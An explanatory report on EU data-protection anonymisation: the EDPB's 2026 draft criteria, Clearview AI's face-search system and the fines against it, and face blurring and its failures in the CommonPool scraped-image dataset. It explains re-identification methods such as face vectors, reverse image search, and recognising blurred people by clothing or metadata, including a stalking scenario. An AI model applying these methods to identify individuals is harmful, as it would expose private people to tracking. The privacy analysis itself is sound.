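According to the EDPB, most documented re-identification techniques already need few resources and run on ordinary hardware. It expects AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to reduce the time and cost further. Gathering additional information can still be expensive when it is scattered or hard to find, but AI may reduce that expense too, at least where the sources are public.

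Scraped data are unusually exposed to this change because they came from pages that were public when the scraper copied them. An agent could research one caption after another in the way the CJEU considered in *OC*. The regulators call periodic reassessment good practice, and data become personal again if the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant.

### The three criteria

The EDPB uses three criteria for the technical part of the assessment. The table draws on its draft and on two commentaries, Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) and PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026).

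| Criterion | Data meet it if | Example of data that fail |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | no combination of attribute values is unique to one individual | Five patient records give sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis, and each combination is different |
| No Linkage | nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same individual in another dataset | A board game shop's purchase records match the collections that customers list on a public website |
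| No Inference | nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from them | A day of location data shows where one app user lives and works |

A "record" here means everything in the dataset that is known to relate to the same individual. Ten rows with photographs of one man form a single record if someone knows they all show him.

An assessor can usually check No Record Isolation from the dataset alone. The more attributes a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique, so the criterion is very hard to meet for photographs.

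The EDPB thinks data are likely to meet the No Linkage criterion if the information is not recorded anywhere else and does not correlate with similar information about the same person. Answers to an opinion survey without demographic details might qualify. Scraped data, however, were already recorded on the website they came from. Adding random errors to the data does not reliably solve this problem, because it is hard to tell whether the errors are large enough to prevent a match.

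No Inference needs the most explanation, because almost any dataset lets people infer something about somebody. An inference is specific if it relates to a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful as well, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the dataset, and not be available from general knowledge or data about the population at large. Someone who reads the statement "Green is a popular colour" might guess that a man called Connor likes green. The guess is personal data about Connor, but that doesn't make the original statement personal data.

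The EDPB describes a test for whether an inference relies on a particular person's data. It compares the original dataset, *D*, with *D′*, the same dataset without anything about John Smith. The assessor runs the same anonymisation process, *A*, on both and tries to infer some property of Smith from each result. If the inference works the same way on *A(D)* and *A(D′)*, it can't come from Smith's data, because *D′* contains none. If it works only on *A(D)*, it relies on his data. By this reasoning, a bank can use anonymised loan histories to estimate the risk of lending to a new applicant without turning those histories into personal data about the applicant.

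Totals can also fail the test. In another of the draft's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year between them. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that five of them form a team costing €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

An identification technique can count as successful even if it is not perfectly accurate and works on only one person in a large dataset, as long as it is reliable enough for somebody to treat that person differently. If an attacker guesses the salaries of a whole workforce and gets one right, but can't tell which, the attack has not identified anybody.

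### Two approaches, and what a failure means

An assessor can apply the criteria in a simplified or a contextual way. In the simplified approach, the assessor ignores differences in what people can access and afford, so a weakness counts against the data if anyone could exploit it. In the contextual approach, the assessor examines the abilities of each relevant person or organisation separately.

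The contextual approach reflects the legal standard, but an assessor who overlooks someone's ability to identify people in the data may wrongly declare personal data anonymous. The EDPB therefore recommends safety margins. The simplified approach may instead lead a controller to treat anonymous data as personal. Controllers can start with the simplified approach and use the contextual one to examine any problems they find. Their critics cannot rely on the simplified approach alone, because failing it does not prove that data are legally personal.

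Data that meet all three criteria under either approach can be considered anonymous. If they fail one, the assessor has to check whether the failure lets anyone identify a person. For a unique record, this means checking whether someone could single out the person it describes. PPC Land retells the draft's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but nothing in them can be used to identify a respondent, so the survey can still be anonymous.

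If a record matches one in another dataset, the assessor looks at the two together. If the combination identifies somebody, the data are personal. Otherwise, the assessor applies the criteria again to the combined information. Sometimes the data fail a criterion only for certain people. If the report on the engineers is confidential, for instance, only those who can obtain it can calculate the sixth salary.

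The draft's medical research example shows how a contextual assessment can favour the holder. An institute has a table of patients' diagnoses with their sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. A friend who knew a patient was in the table might find that patient's diagnosis. The institute keeps the table under strong security, but still considers hackers, public authorities and people who might receive it by mistake. It concludes that none of them would know who was in the table, and that the patients' friends are extremely unlikely ever to see it.

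### One scraped record, from start to finish

Suppose that a scraper copies a photograph of a woman in a beekeeper's veil, lifting a frame out of a blue hive on a flat roof. The caption is "Velmark's youngest firefighter checks her hives, June 2021". The source address leads to a page on a beekeeping club's website, which gives her name as Jana Orlik. The photograph, the caption and the address make up one row of a dataset that a compiler wants to publish and call anonymous. (The town, the club and Orlik are invented.)

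The row relates to a natural person by content, whether or not she is wearing a veil. The compiler wants the row to be anonymous to anyone who downloads it, which could include Orlik's colleagues and neighbours.

The EDPB recommends first mapping the data and the additional information that these people can reach, because this catches the simple cases before the criteria are applied. Data are clearly not anonymous if they contain somebody's name, email address, phone number or social security number, or codes that are easy to turn back into such details. The same is true if other attributes clearly identify people, or if somebody is clearly using the data to evaluate or influence a specific individual. The row contains no name, but the assessment can stop here because Velmark has only one youngest firefighter at a time, and anyone who opens the source address can find out who she is.

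The compiler then deletes the address and shortens the caption to "Firefighter checks her hives". The row no longer identifies anyone at a glance, so the compiler has to go through the criteria, starting with the simplified approach.

The row fails No Record Isolation because, although the dataset may contain thousands of beekeepers, hardly any will appear with the same roof, hive and gloves. It also fails No Linkage, because the club's page still shows the same photograph and a reverse image search can lead a user from the row to that page.

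It is less clear whether the dataset meets the "No Inference" criterion. Orlik's fire service pager is visible on her belt, so someone who has found her name could infer that she was tending her bees while on duty, which might get her in trouble with her employer. However, they could infer this from the club's page even if the compiler dropped the row, so the inference arguably does not rely on the dataset.

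Nothing turns on that argument here, because the matching page names her. Under the simplified approach, the row is not anonymous.

The compiler can still try the contextual approach and argue that no real person would go to the trouble of identifying Orlik, but the search takes a few minutes and costs nothing. The dataset and the club's page are both public, and the EDPB accepts that anybody may be able to access public data. A licence clause against the search is not a legal ban, and most users' lack of interest in Orlik counts for little. Her colleagues would recognise the roof without searching. The row is therefore personal data for those who can identify her and, by the reasoning in *Scania*, indirectly for the compiler who supplies it.

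The outcome would be less certain if the club had taken the page down years ago and no copies remained. Identification never depended on seeing Orlik's face, and without the page it would depend mainly on people who know the roof. The research institute could discount the patients' friends because it kept its table locked away, but a compiler who publishes a dataset can't discount Orlik's colleagues. If the compiler published only the number of beekeepers in the collection, that figure would almost certainly be anonymous.

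### What changes from 2014

The draft would replace Opinion 05/2014, which the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, adopted in April 2014. According to Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom*, the opinion's three criteria of singling out, linkability and inference survive in substance under new names. The main change to them is a more detailed test for inference.

The change from singling out to No Record Isolation reflects the draft's distinction between finding a unique record and singling out a person. This distinction is why the cinema survey can pass. The draft also incorporates the relative approach from *SRB*.

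A controller who assessed a dataset as anonymous under the 2014 opinion before the new guidelines came out does not have to repeat the assessment, although the EDPB recommends periodic checks. Controllers who made no such assessment cannot rely on this exception.

The regulators had already applied a similar test to trained models in Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024. Under that opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, even though it stores numerical weights rather than copies of its training pictures or texts. It is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract those data from it directly or obtain them through queries, deliberately or not. Authorities have to judge this case by case, considering the means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB's 2026 draft treats the same danger as a problem of inference, so a model fails if prompting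 it produces specific and meaningful information about a particular person. Passing the test would not make the model's training dataset anonymous.

### Too burdensome or too permissive

In *Anonymisation After SRB*, the Substack writer digidata welcomes the relative approach but considers the procedure too hard to use, calling the draft "a good legal map but a poor engineering standard". The draft does not explain when to use particular anonymisation techniques, so a small company or a hospital can't easily tell whether it has done enough. Its list of possible attackers is so broad that a contextual assessment could turn into a worst-case one. It also gives no timetable for reassessment and leaves it unclear who is responsible after data have been passed on.

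digidata also thinks that the regulators undervalue contracts, which in practice often work together with audits, access logs and separately stored keys. The proposed remedy is a rebuttable presumption: a controller who uses recognised methods, tests them and submits to an independent audit could presume that the data are anonymous for defined recipients and purposes.

Law firms make a milder form of the same complaint. Sidley calls the standard of evidence demanding. Stephenson Harwood considers the draft stricter than many organisations' current practice on contractors, legal bans and contracts.

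The EDPB answers some of these complaints in the draft. It argues that datasets and attacks vary too much for a single method, that not every attacker is relevant in every case, and that controllers who want convenience can use the simplified approach. It says it is cautious because the GDPR stops protecting people once their data count as anonymous. The complaints seem strongest for controlled sharing, such as between a hospital and a research institute, where the outcome may depend on fine judgements about security and access. They matter less for a public collection of scraped photographs. More technical detail would not have helped the compiler of Orlik's row much, because one search could connect the picture to her name.

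Critics on the other side have mostly attacked the relative approach itself, in the debate over *SRB* and the Digital Omnibus, rather than this draft. digidata's *Context Is Not a Loophole*, which argues against these critics, reports that noyb saw "very little room" for exempting pseudonyms from the GDPR and stressed that *SRB* concerned specific facts. The critics fear that a company could take personal data outside the GDPR by handing them to somebody who can't read the names.

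The rule on contractors blocks the simplest version of that scheme. The EDPB also follows *Scania* where a recipient may pass data to somebody who can identify the people in them. digidata thinks this answers the objection, but the answer is less complete where an independent recipient later obtains identifying information. The data then become personal again, but the change may go unnoticed unless the recipient reassesses them, which is only good practice.

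A dispute about Google has raised doubts about how firmly the regulators will hold to their position on contracts. The Digital Markets Act requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data, including queries and clicks, with rival search engines, and the European Commission was drawing up measures to anonymise that data. The EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), sent comments on the measures in May. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the regulators accepted contract-backed anonymisation for click data that they themselves called highly unique.

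Talus had tried to keep the letter from becoming a precedent, calling the comments "highly contextual" and warning that the measures might not achieve anonymisation elsewhere. The arrangement also differs from a public download in ways that matter under the draft. The Commission can impose the measures on Alphabet by law, and the letter urges it to monitor closely how they work. A compiler who attaches a licence to a file that anyone can copy has no regulator to impose the terms or monitor how they work.

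## Clearview AI and the identifiability of photographs without names

Jana Orlik's row failed the regulators' draft test largely because her beekeeping club still showed the same photograph beside her name. A portrait can also end up in a dataset with no caption, no address and no surviving copy elsewhere. If the face is clear but nobody at the company recognises it, the compiler may well think the picture identifies no one.

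Clearview AI, a company based in New York, built its business on identifying people in photographs without names. It copies photographs of faces from the web and sells searches of them. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, the United Kingdom, Greece, France, Austria and the Netherlands decided it was breaking the law.

### How a face search works

*Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023), the First-tier Tribunal's decision on the company's British appeal, describes the system using evidence from Clearview's general counsel. Programs called crawlers copy images from public web pages. Face detection software then picks out the images that contain a face, and Clearview discards the rest. With each image it keeps, Clearview stores the web address the image came from, any accompanying text and, for social media images, the profile name.

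Next, a machine-learning algorithm converts each face into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Two photographs of the same person should produce points that lie close together, even if the lighting and the haircut differ. A common way to measure the distance between two vectors *x* and *y* is:

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²)

Suppose a system represents each face with three numbers (real vectors are much longer), and a stranger's face becomes (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). A stored face at (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) is about 0.14 away, and another at (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) is about 1.0 away. If the system counts anything closer than 0.3 as a match, it returns only the nearer face.

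A large database needs a strict cut-off for matches. Clearview had over 20 billion images in October 2022 and was adding an estimated 75 million a day. If two different people passed as a match once in every 100 million comparisons, a single search of 20 billion faces would still produce about 200 false matches. Clearview's search engine returns nothing if no stored face is close enough. The First-tier Tribunal recorded accuracy above 99% on a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but that score doesn't measure how often a search with a blurry frame from a security camera succeeds.

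The client sees up to 120 thumbnails in order of similarity. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber one a weaker likeness. Clicking a thumbnail enlarges the picture and shows its web address, and a button opens the page it came from.

### From a face to a name

Clearview's software does not confirm who somebody is, or even that two pictures show the same person. The company's code of conduct calls the results "indicative not definitive" and requires clients to verify an identity by other means. The First-tier Tribunal accepted that clients, not Clearview, draw conclusions from the results.

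The tribunal saw examples of successful searches that had allowed clients to work out people's names, partners, jobs, whereabouts and arrests. Some of this information came from the pictures and some from the web pages they came from. The judges noted that a person could find the same information through an ordinary web search, but that it would take longer and depend on choosing good search terms.

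Under the GDPR, the company's disclaimer makes little difference to whether a photograph is personal data, because personal data includes information about people who can be identified indirectly. The linked page supplies the missing name, as the internet provider's records did in *Breyer*, but getting it takes one click rather than a criminal investigation. Under the EDPB's draft, the match does not have to be certain.

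Face search can also find more than the reverse image search that led to Orlik. A reverse image search mainly looks for copies of the same picture, so it may fail once those copies are gone, whereas a face search needs only another picture of the same person. Suppose a tourist's snapshot from 2014 shows a woman at a railway station, and the tourist never learned who she was. In 2021 the dental practice where she works puts her portrait and name on its website. A face search could now lead from the unchanged snapshot to her name, even if the tourist has deleted the original.

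An unsuccessful Clearview search doesn't prove that a photograph is anonymous. Clearview's crawlers can't open password-protected pages, and they don't copy from TikTok or Snapchat. A matching picture may also enter the database later, and clients can ask to be alerted if one does, although few use this function.

### Photographs and biometric data

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, explained why Clearview's photographs are personal data. Its *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022) gives two ways a picture can make someone identifiable. People may recognise the person in it, or somebody may compare it with another picture that is attached to a known identity. The comparison can be "automated or non-automated", so it need not involve face recognition software. The committee relied on two CJEU judgments about recorded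 images, from 2014 and 2019, so its approach to photographs was not new.

Clearview's vectors belong to a narrower legal category, biometric data. Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The article gives facial images as an example, but under Recital 51 photographs fall within the definition only when processed by specific technical means that allow unique identification or authentication.

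Clearview thus holds two kinds of personal data about the same face. The CNIL distinguished the source image from the vector, which it called a biometric template. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, whereas processing an ordinary photograph requires one of the lawful bases in Article 6, which include legitimate interest.

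The Austrian authority applied Articles 9 and 6 separately. According to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), it held that scanning the complainant's face and turning his features into vectors breached Article 9. For any data outside Article 9, it found under Article 6 that his interests clearly outweighed Clearview's commercial ones. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* reports that the Dutch authority also found breaches of both articles. The Italian order, summarised in the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022), covers both "standard and biometric data".

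On this reading, someone who collects portraits but never converts the faces into vectors probably holds no biometric data. Running a face detector does not change that, because it locates faces without identifying them. A developer who computed face vectors to find every picture of the same man would probably be processing biometric data.

A dataset can contain personal data even if it contains no biometric data. If Clearview deleted all its vectors, it would still hold billions of photographs of recognisable people.

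The CNIL treated the pictures as personal data even though they were public, and it rejected legitimate interest as a basis for processing them. People who put a photograph online can expect others to look at it from time to time, but not to use it to build face recognition software that most of them have never heard of.

### Fines and appeals

The table lists the six decisions. The British figure comes from the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), and the Greek entry from noyb's *Second € 20 Mio Fine for Clearview AI* (2022).

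| Country | Date | Fine | Orders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Stop scraping and processing data on people in Italy, and erase what it holds | EDPB |
| United Kingdom | 18 May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Enforcement notice, under appeal | Upper Tribunal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop processing biometric data on people in Greece, and delete existing data | noyb |
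| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Stop unlawful collection in France and delete the data, or pay €100,000 for each day of delay | CNIL |
| Austria | 10 May 2023 | None | Erase the complainant's data and appoint an EU representative | EDPB |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the violations, with penalties for non-compliance | EDPB |

France later imposed a further €5.2 million penalty on Clearview for not complying, according to DataGuidance (2022). noyb says the company ignored the EU decisions rather than challenging them. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) describes noyb's attempt to see whether criminal law works better. Clearview's chief legal officer told the Associated Press that the Dutch decision was "unlawful" and "unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI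 Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024). In the United States, people have sued Clearview under Illinois biometric law.

Clearview's refusal to take part makes the EU decisions somewhat weaker as precedents. The CNIL heard no defence, and no court reviewed the authorities' reasoning about Clearview because there was no appeal.

In Britain the company did appeal, mainly on jurisdiction. The First-tier Tribunal ruled in its favour on 17 October 2023 because its clients were foreign law enforcement and security agencies. On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling and sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law. Clearview then got permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal, which began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The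 company argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

The British case has so far not depended on whether a stranger's photograph is personal data, and none of the questions the First-tier Tribunal set itself concerned that point. The Upper Tribunal did hold that monitoring behaviour can include automated collection and sorting for possible later profiling, even by somebody else, and does not require human "watchfulness". This is only an indirect argument against developers who never look at their training pictures, because the judges were interpreting the rules on territorial reach rather than the definition of personal data.

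### Holders without a face search tool

A university laboratory that holds a scraped dataset can fairly object that it is not Clearview and can't use Clearview. In May 2020 the company decided to cut off users who were not working for government agencies on law enforcement or national security. Clearview had no clients in the UK or the EU when the First-tier Tribunal heard its case. Claims Journal reports that the Dutch authority has warned companies in the Netherlands that using the service is illegal. Under *Breyer*, a means of identification that the law prohibits does not normally count. If nobody else offered face search, a European laboratory that did not share its pictures would have a reasonable argument that they were anonymous.

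However, sites such as PimEyes have offered face searches of the open web to the public. Clearview's test score doesn't show how accurate these sites are, because they use their own algorithms and collections of pictures. They can also find only people whose pictures they have indexed. But someone trying to name a stranger may need only one good result, and can compare the faces by eye before accepting it.

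European rules on biometric data may prohibit the laboratory from running strangers' faces through a face-search site. But if the laboratory publishes the dataset, it also has to consider people who download it in countries without such rules.

A searcher can also start from a known person and look for them in the dataset, without using a commercial service. Suppose a man has a photograph of his former wife. With freely available face recognition software, he can turn her face into a vector, do the same for every face in a downloaded dataset, and use the dataset in place of Clearview's database. Any matches may show him where she has been and with whom. Processing all 12.8 billion CommonPool entries would take a great deal of computing, but an ordinary desktop computer could process a subset of a million pictures. Clearview's own training sessions for clients covered searching with a picture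 of a known person to find out where they were or what they were doing.

In many scraped datasets, people can be identified without face search. A CommonPool row, like a Clearview record, already holds the web address and text that may lead to a name, so Clearview mainly adds the ability to search by face.

People who know someone, as OC's colleagues did, need no software to identify them, and they usually recognise a clear photograph more easily than a description. A laboratory that keeps unlabelled portraits on a locked server can argue that no acquaintance will ever see them, but it would still have to explain why its own staff could not reasonably look up a face. The argument therefore works best for pictures that show very little of anyone.

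### Pictures too poor to identify anyone

Face search fails if there is no usable face. If a hiker is a few pixels tall or has her back to the camera, the detector may find nothing, or the resulting vector may be too imprecise to pass the cut-off. Clearview gives clients a tool to lighten and improve low-resolution pictures, but no software can reliably restore features the camera never recorded.

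In a beach photograph taken from a cliff, a swimmer may appear only as a dark speck. He is almost certainly not identifiable from it if the picture has no caption, address or location data, and no clearer version exists. A caption reading "Our postman's daily swim, Eskholm" (an invented village) would make him identifiable, however small the speck. He may also be identifiable if the dataset contains only a thumbnail but links to the full-size original, in which his face is clear. The compiler therefore has to consider the sharpest version that people can reasonably obtain, not just the copy in the dataset.

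Turning away from the camera gives similarly uneven protection. A man photographed from behind in a crowded station may be impossible to identify, but his neighbours might immediately recognise him from the same angle outside his own house. Distinctive clothes, a tattoo, a companion whose face is visible or a clearer picture taken a second later can also make him identifiable. Location data can help too, but after searching 3 billion of its images in January 2022, Clearview estimated that only about 2% of its collection still had them.

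Even if nobody in a picture is identifiable, its row in the dataset may be personal data about the photographer. If a beach picture came from a social media profile and the row includes the profile's name and the date, the row shows where a named person probably was that day.

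## Blurred faces in the CommonPool dataset

CommonPool's curators blurred every face their software detected. The software missed some faces, and a person whose face it blurred may still be identifiable from the rest of the picture, or from the text and links stored with it.

### How the blurring works

Gadre and colleagues used SCRFD, a freely available face detector that gives each possible face a confidence score, and kept those that scored above 0.3. To reduce computation, they ran SCRFD on copies of the images shrunk to fit within 224 by 224 pixels, which makes small faces harder to find.

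The download script then applies a Gaussian blur to the box around each face, replacing every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A neighbour at a distance of *r* pixels gets a weight proportional to:

e^(−r² / 2σ²)

σ controls how far the blur spreads. If σ is 5, a pixel 5 steps away counts about 61% as much as the one in the centre, and a pixel 15 steps away only about 1%. Fine details such as eyelashes vanish, but broad patterns such as a dark beard under a pale forehead remain faintly visible. Blurred faces therefore tend to look different from one another, whereas a solid black box looks the same over any face.

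The curators took the blurring procedure from Yang, Yau and colleagues, who had tested it on ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. Their paper, *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, found that hiding faces did not hurt a model's ability to recognise objects, but described the method as coming "without any formal guarantee of privacy".

Blurring reduced accuracy only slightly in CommonPool too. Gadre and colleagues trained models with and without it, and found that blurring lowered accuracy on a standard object recognition test from 28.7% to 28.2% with one way of filtering the data, and from 20.9% to 19.6% with another. A developer who wants a model to match pictures with descriptions therefore has little reason to switch the blurring off. The curators warn that it may do more harm to models that generate pictures, which sometimes have to produce faces, so developers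 of image generators have a reason to override the default. If they do, they hold ordinary photographs of recognisable people, and the blurring does not affect their legal position.

### Faces the software missed

The curators tested the face detector SCRFD on 3,293 random images and checked the results by eye. Its recall was 90.53%, meaning that it found every clearly visible human face in about nine out of ten images that had any. Its precision was 75.87%, so roughly a quarter of the images it flagged contained no real face. The curators worried less about these false alarms because blurring a cartoon doesn't harm anyone's privacy.

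The reported percentages imply that 528 of the 3,293 test images had visible faces, and that SCRFD missed at least one face in 50 of them. Gadre and colleagues did not extrapolate this to the whole pool, but at the same rate, about 194 million of the 12.8 billion images would contain a face that SCRFD missed. Because this estimate is based on only 50 images with missed faces, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 140 and 250 million.

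#### The audit's check with a second detector

For their audit, Hong and colleagues downloaded the small version of CommonPool in April 2025 with the default settings. Its 12.8 million rows were chosen at random from the full pool, so multiplying a count from the small version by 1,000 gives an estimate for the full pool. About 21.4% of the image links no longer worked. For most of their searches, including those for resumes and identity documents, they used software to flag likely cases and then inspected these by hand.

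To check for faces, the auditors ran Amazon's Rekognition as a second detector on 100,000 random images. In the curators' test, Rekognition had done slightly better than SCRFD, with a recall of 93.75%. In the auditors' sample, Rekognition found more faces than SCRFD in about 3,000 images, including 1,445 where SCRFD had found none. The auditors looked through all 1,445.

| What the image showed | Number | Share |
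|---|---|---|
| At least one human face | 854 | 59.1% |
| A drawing or cartoon | 357 | 24.7% |
| No face (a false alarm by Rekognition) | 234 | 16.2% |

The download script would have left all 854 images with human faces entirely unblurred. Scaled up to the full pool, this gives:

854 ÷ 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million images

The audit gives a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 119 million. This includes a Bonferroni correction, which widens the interval because the audit makes several estimates at once. Press reports quote 102 million, a figure from an earlier version of the audit that matches the lower end of the uncorrected interval.

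Hong and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. They counted only images in which SCRFD found no face, which left out roughly 1,500 others in which it may have found one face and missed another. They also couldn't count faces that both detectors missed, and Rekognition failed on 33 of the 528 images with visible faces in the curators' test. These omissions probably explain much of the gap between their 109 million and the 194 million that the curators' test implies.

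The estimate covers all 12.8 billion rows, so in one respect it may be too high for somebody who downloads the pool now. If a fifth of the links are dead, as in the audit's sample, that person would receive closer to 86 million of these images. People who downloaded the pool in 2023 would have received more.

#### How much a missed face reveals

In most of the 854 images with a missed face, the face took up less than 400 square pixels, the area of a 20-by-20 square. The auditors accept that such a small face may be hard to identify on its own, but they also found many sharp, high-quality ones.

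A face that is small in the dataset may be larger in the original photograph online. The curators shrank images on download so that the longer side was at most 512 pixels. If the original was 4,000 pixels wide, a face 20 pixels wide in the shrunken copy is about 156 pixels wide in the original, which could be enough for a face search. Since a compiler has to consider the sharpest version that people can reasonably obtain, it is less reassuring that the missed faces are small while the originals are still online.

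The auditors also found a location in 155 of the 854 images or their captions, and a name in 52. Forty-eight images clearly showed a child under 13. Some of the images were screenshots that showed an unblurred profile picture beside the person's full name. By the same calculation as before, 52 in 100,000 would mean that more than 6 million images in the full pool combine an unblurred face with a name, although an estimate based on 52 cases could easily be off by a quarter.

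The errors may not affect everyone equally. Gadre and colleagues had checked SCRFD for bias on FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by demographic group. The detector found the central face in every picture, but central faces are easy to detect. Hong and colleagues compared 400 single-face images in which SCRFD had detected the face with 400 in which it had missed it. The missed faces were on average less than a third of the size of the detected ones, and the pictures were darker. Rekognition also estimated that the people in them were younger, at 26 rather than 34 on average. Hong and colleagues caution that such estimates are unreliable, and their comparison can't show whether the darker pictures reflect skin tone or poor lighting. They mention skin tone because earlier research has found that detectors work less well on darker skin.

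### Recognising people whose faces are blurred

SCRFD detects most faces, even allowing for an underestimate of its errors. The curators' test implies that it found every visible face in nearly 1.9 billion of CommonPool's images. Neither the curators nor the auditors measured how many people in those images are still recognisable. Hong and colleagues left that to future work, so the evidence comes from experiments on other collections.

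#### Guessing who is behind the blur

In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov tested whether a neural network could recognise faces that YouTube's privacy tool had blurred. They blurred ten grey-scale portraits of each of 40 people, trained the network on eight of each person's portraits and tested it on the other two.

The network's first guess was right 57.75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing and 95% for the same kind of network on unblurred portraits. The right person was among its top five guesses 85.75% of the time. The researchers were "at a complete loss" when they tried to recognise the blurred faces by sight. Someone who checks a blurred dataset by eye can therefore miss faces that a program could still identify.

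The same study reports a similar accuracy, 57%, on photographs of 530 celebrities that were pixelated, not blurred. Pixelation replaces each square of an image with its average colour.

Hong and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that AI can reverse blurring, but the network only chose between 40 people whose pictures it had been trained on. It did not reconstruct anybody's face. The experimenters had clear photographs of all 40 people and knew that the blurred face belonged to one of them. An employer trying to identify a member of staff in a blurred protest photograph is in much the same position, but a stranger who comes across a blurred face in CommonPool has no list of candidates.

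Programs that produce a sharp face from a blurred one fill in the missing detail with features typical of faces in general, so the result can look convincing but resemble the wrong person. The picture helps to identify somebody only if it is close enough to the real face for a search to find a match or for an acquaintance to recognise the person.

#### Clothes, bodies and surroundings

A blur over the face leaves the rest of the person visible. *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) measured how much that reveals. The researchers used about 40,000 Flickr photographs of about 2,000 people and built a system that examined the head, the body and the whole scene. The system was given around ten labelled photographs of each person, and then had to name the people in other photographs.

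The table gives the share of people it named correctly when it judged each person separately. The last column shows the score for always guessing whoever appears most often.

| Photographs to recognise | Head visible | Head blurred | Head blacked out | Most common person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same event as the named ones | 91.5% | 86.7% | 80.9% | 1.0% |
| From a different day | 47.4% | 28.8% | 14.7% | 4.7% |

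At the same event, blurring hardly lowered the system's recognition score. Even blacking out the whole head lowered it by only about ten percentage points, because people were still wearing the same clothes in the same place. On other days, blurring lowered the score much more, and blacking out the head lowered it further still. With an average of little more than one named photograph per person, the system still recognised 63.1% of blurred people at the same event and 22.2% on other days.

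Oh and colleagues then let the system compare the photographs in an album with one another. If a person's head was hidden in only one picture, the system could sometimes identify them from other pictures that showed it. Comparing photographs raised the score for blacked-out heads on different days from 15% to 39%.

That result matters for missed faces, because one missed face may make a person identifiable both in that image and in other rows where her face was blurred. Suppose a sports club posts 30 photographs of a race and a scraper copies them all. If SCRFD misses one runner's face in a single picture, her shirt and running number could link that picture to the others, where her face was detected and blurred.

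The experiment is also limited as evidence about CommonPool. The system chose from a set of known people and was given the location of each head. The experiment included only people who appeared in several photographs, whereas many people in a scraped dataset probably appear once.

#### Results from 2016 and identifiability now

These percentages are ten years old, and computer vision has improved greatly since then. McPherson and colleagues said at the time that a more sophisticated network would probably have beaten their simple one. The figures of 57.75% and 28.8% are therefore not reliable estimates of the success rate somebody could achieve in 2026, and they are even less reliable as upper limits.

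Backgrounds have probably become more revealing too. McPherson and colleagues noted in 2016 that trained models were already better than humans at working out where a photograph was taken. A shop sign, a church tower or a row of street lamps may narrow the search to one town, and a date or an unusual activity can then narrow it to a few people. Because the legal test considers current technology, a compiler can't rely on old experiments to show that a blurred person is safe from identification.

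### What the blur does not cover

Recognising somebody from a raincoat takes some skill or software, but in CommonPool there are often easier ways to identify a person than from the picture itself.

#### Captions and text in the picture

Hong and colleagues ran Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal details, on the captions of all 12.8 million rows and on the text inside the images. It flagged possible names in about 1.3 million captions and in the text of about 3.3 million images, but many of these were false alarms.

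The auditors' hand-checked results are more reliable. They looked for rows that gave somebody's full name together with their sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and confirmed 142. Of these, 139 showed human faces. SCRFD had found a face in only 119 of the 139, so it left about one picture in seven unblurred. Blurring did not hide who the other 119 rows were about, because the caption or the text in the picture still contained the name. One row in the sample showed a couple and named a high school student attending a queer event. It came from a news article for which the student had given an interview.

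#### Camera metadata

Cameras and phones store extra information, known as Exif tags, in image files. These tags can include the camera owner's name and when and where the picture was taken. CommonPool's link table does not list these tags, but the download tool reads them from each image file and saves them with the picture.

About 102,000 images in the audit's sample had a location tag, roughly 1% of those that downloaded successfully. The tool had garbled the tags' contents, so the auditors extracted them again for a random 5,000 of these images. They found precise coordinates in 28.6% of the 5,000, and about 6% of the images with precise coordinates also carried a full name. If the 5,000 are typical, around 29,000 images in the small version reveal exactly where they were taken, and the full pool would contain about a thousand times as many.

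The name in a tag usually belongs to the photographer rather than the person in the picture, but many people photograph their families at home. If a picture shows a child in a garden and the coordinates point to one house, a neighbour can work out whose child it is even though the face is blurred.

#### The address of the original

According to DataComp's instructions for contestants, the download script by default saves the table of web addresses and captions in a folder next to the image folder. A user who accepts the defaults therefore has both the blurred images and the web addresses of the unblurred originals on the same disk.

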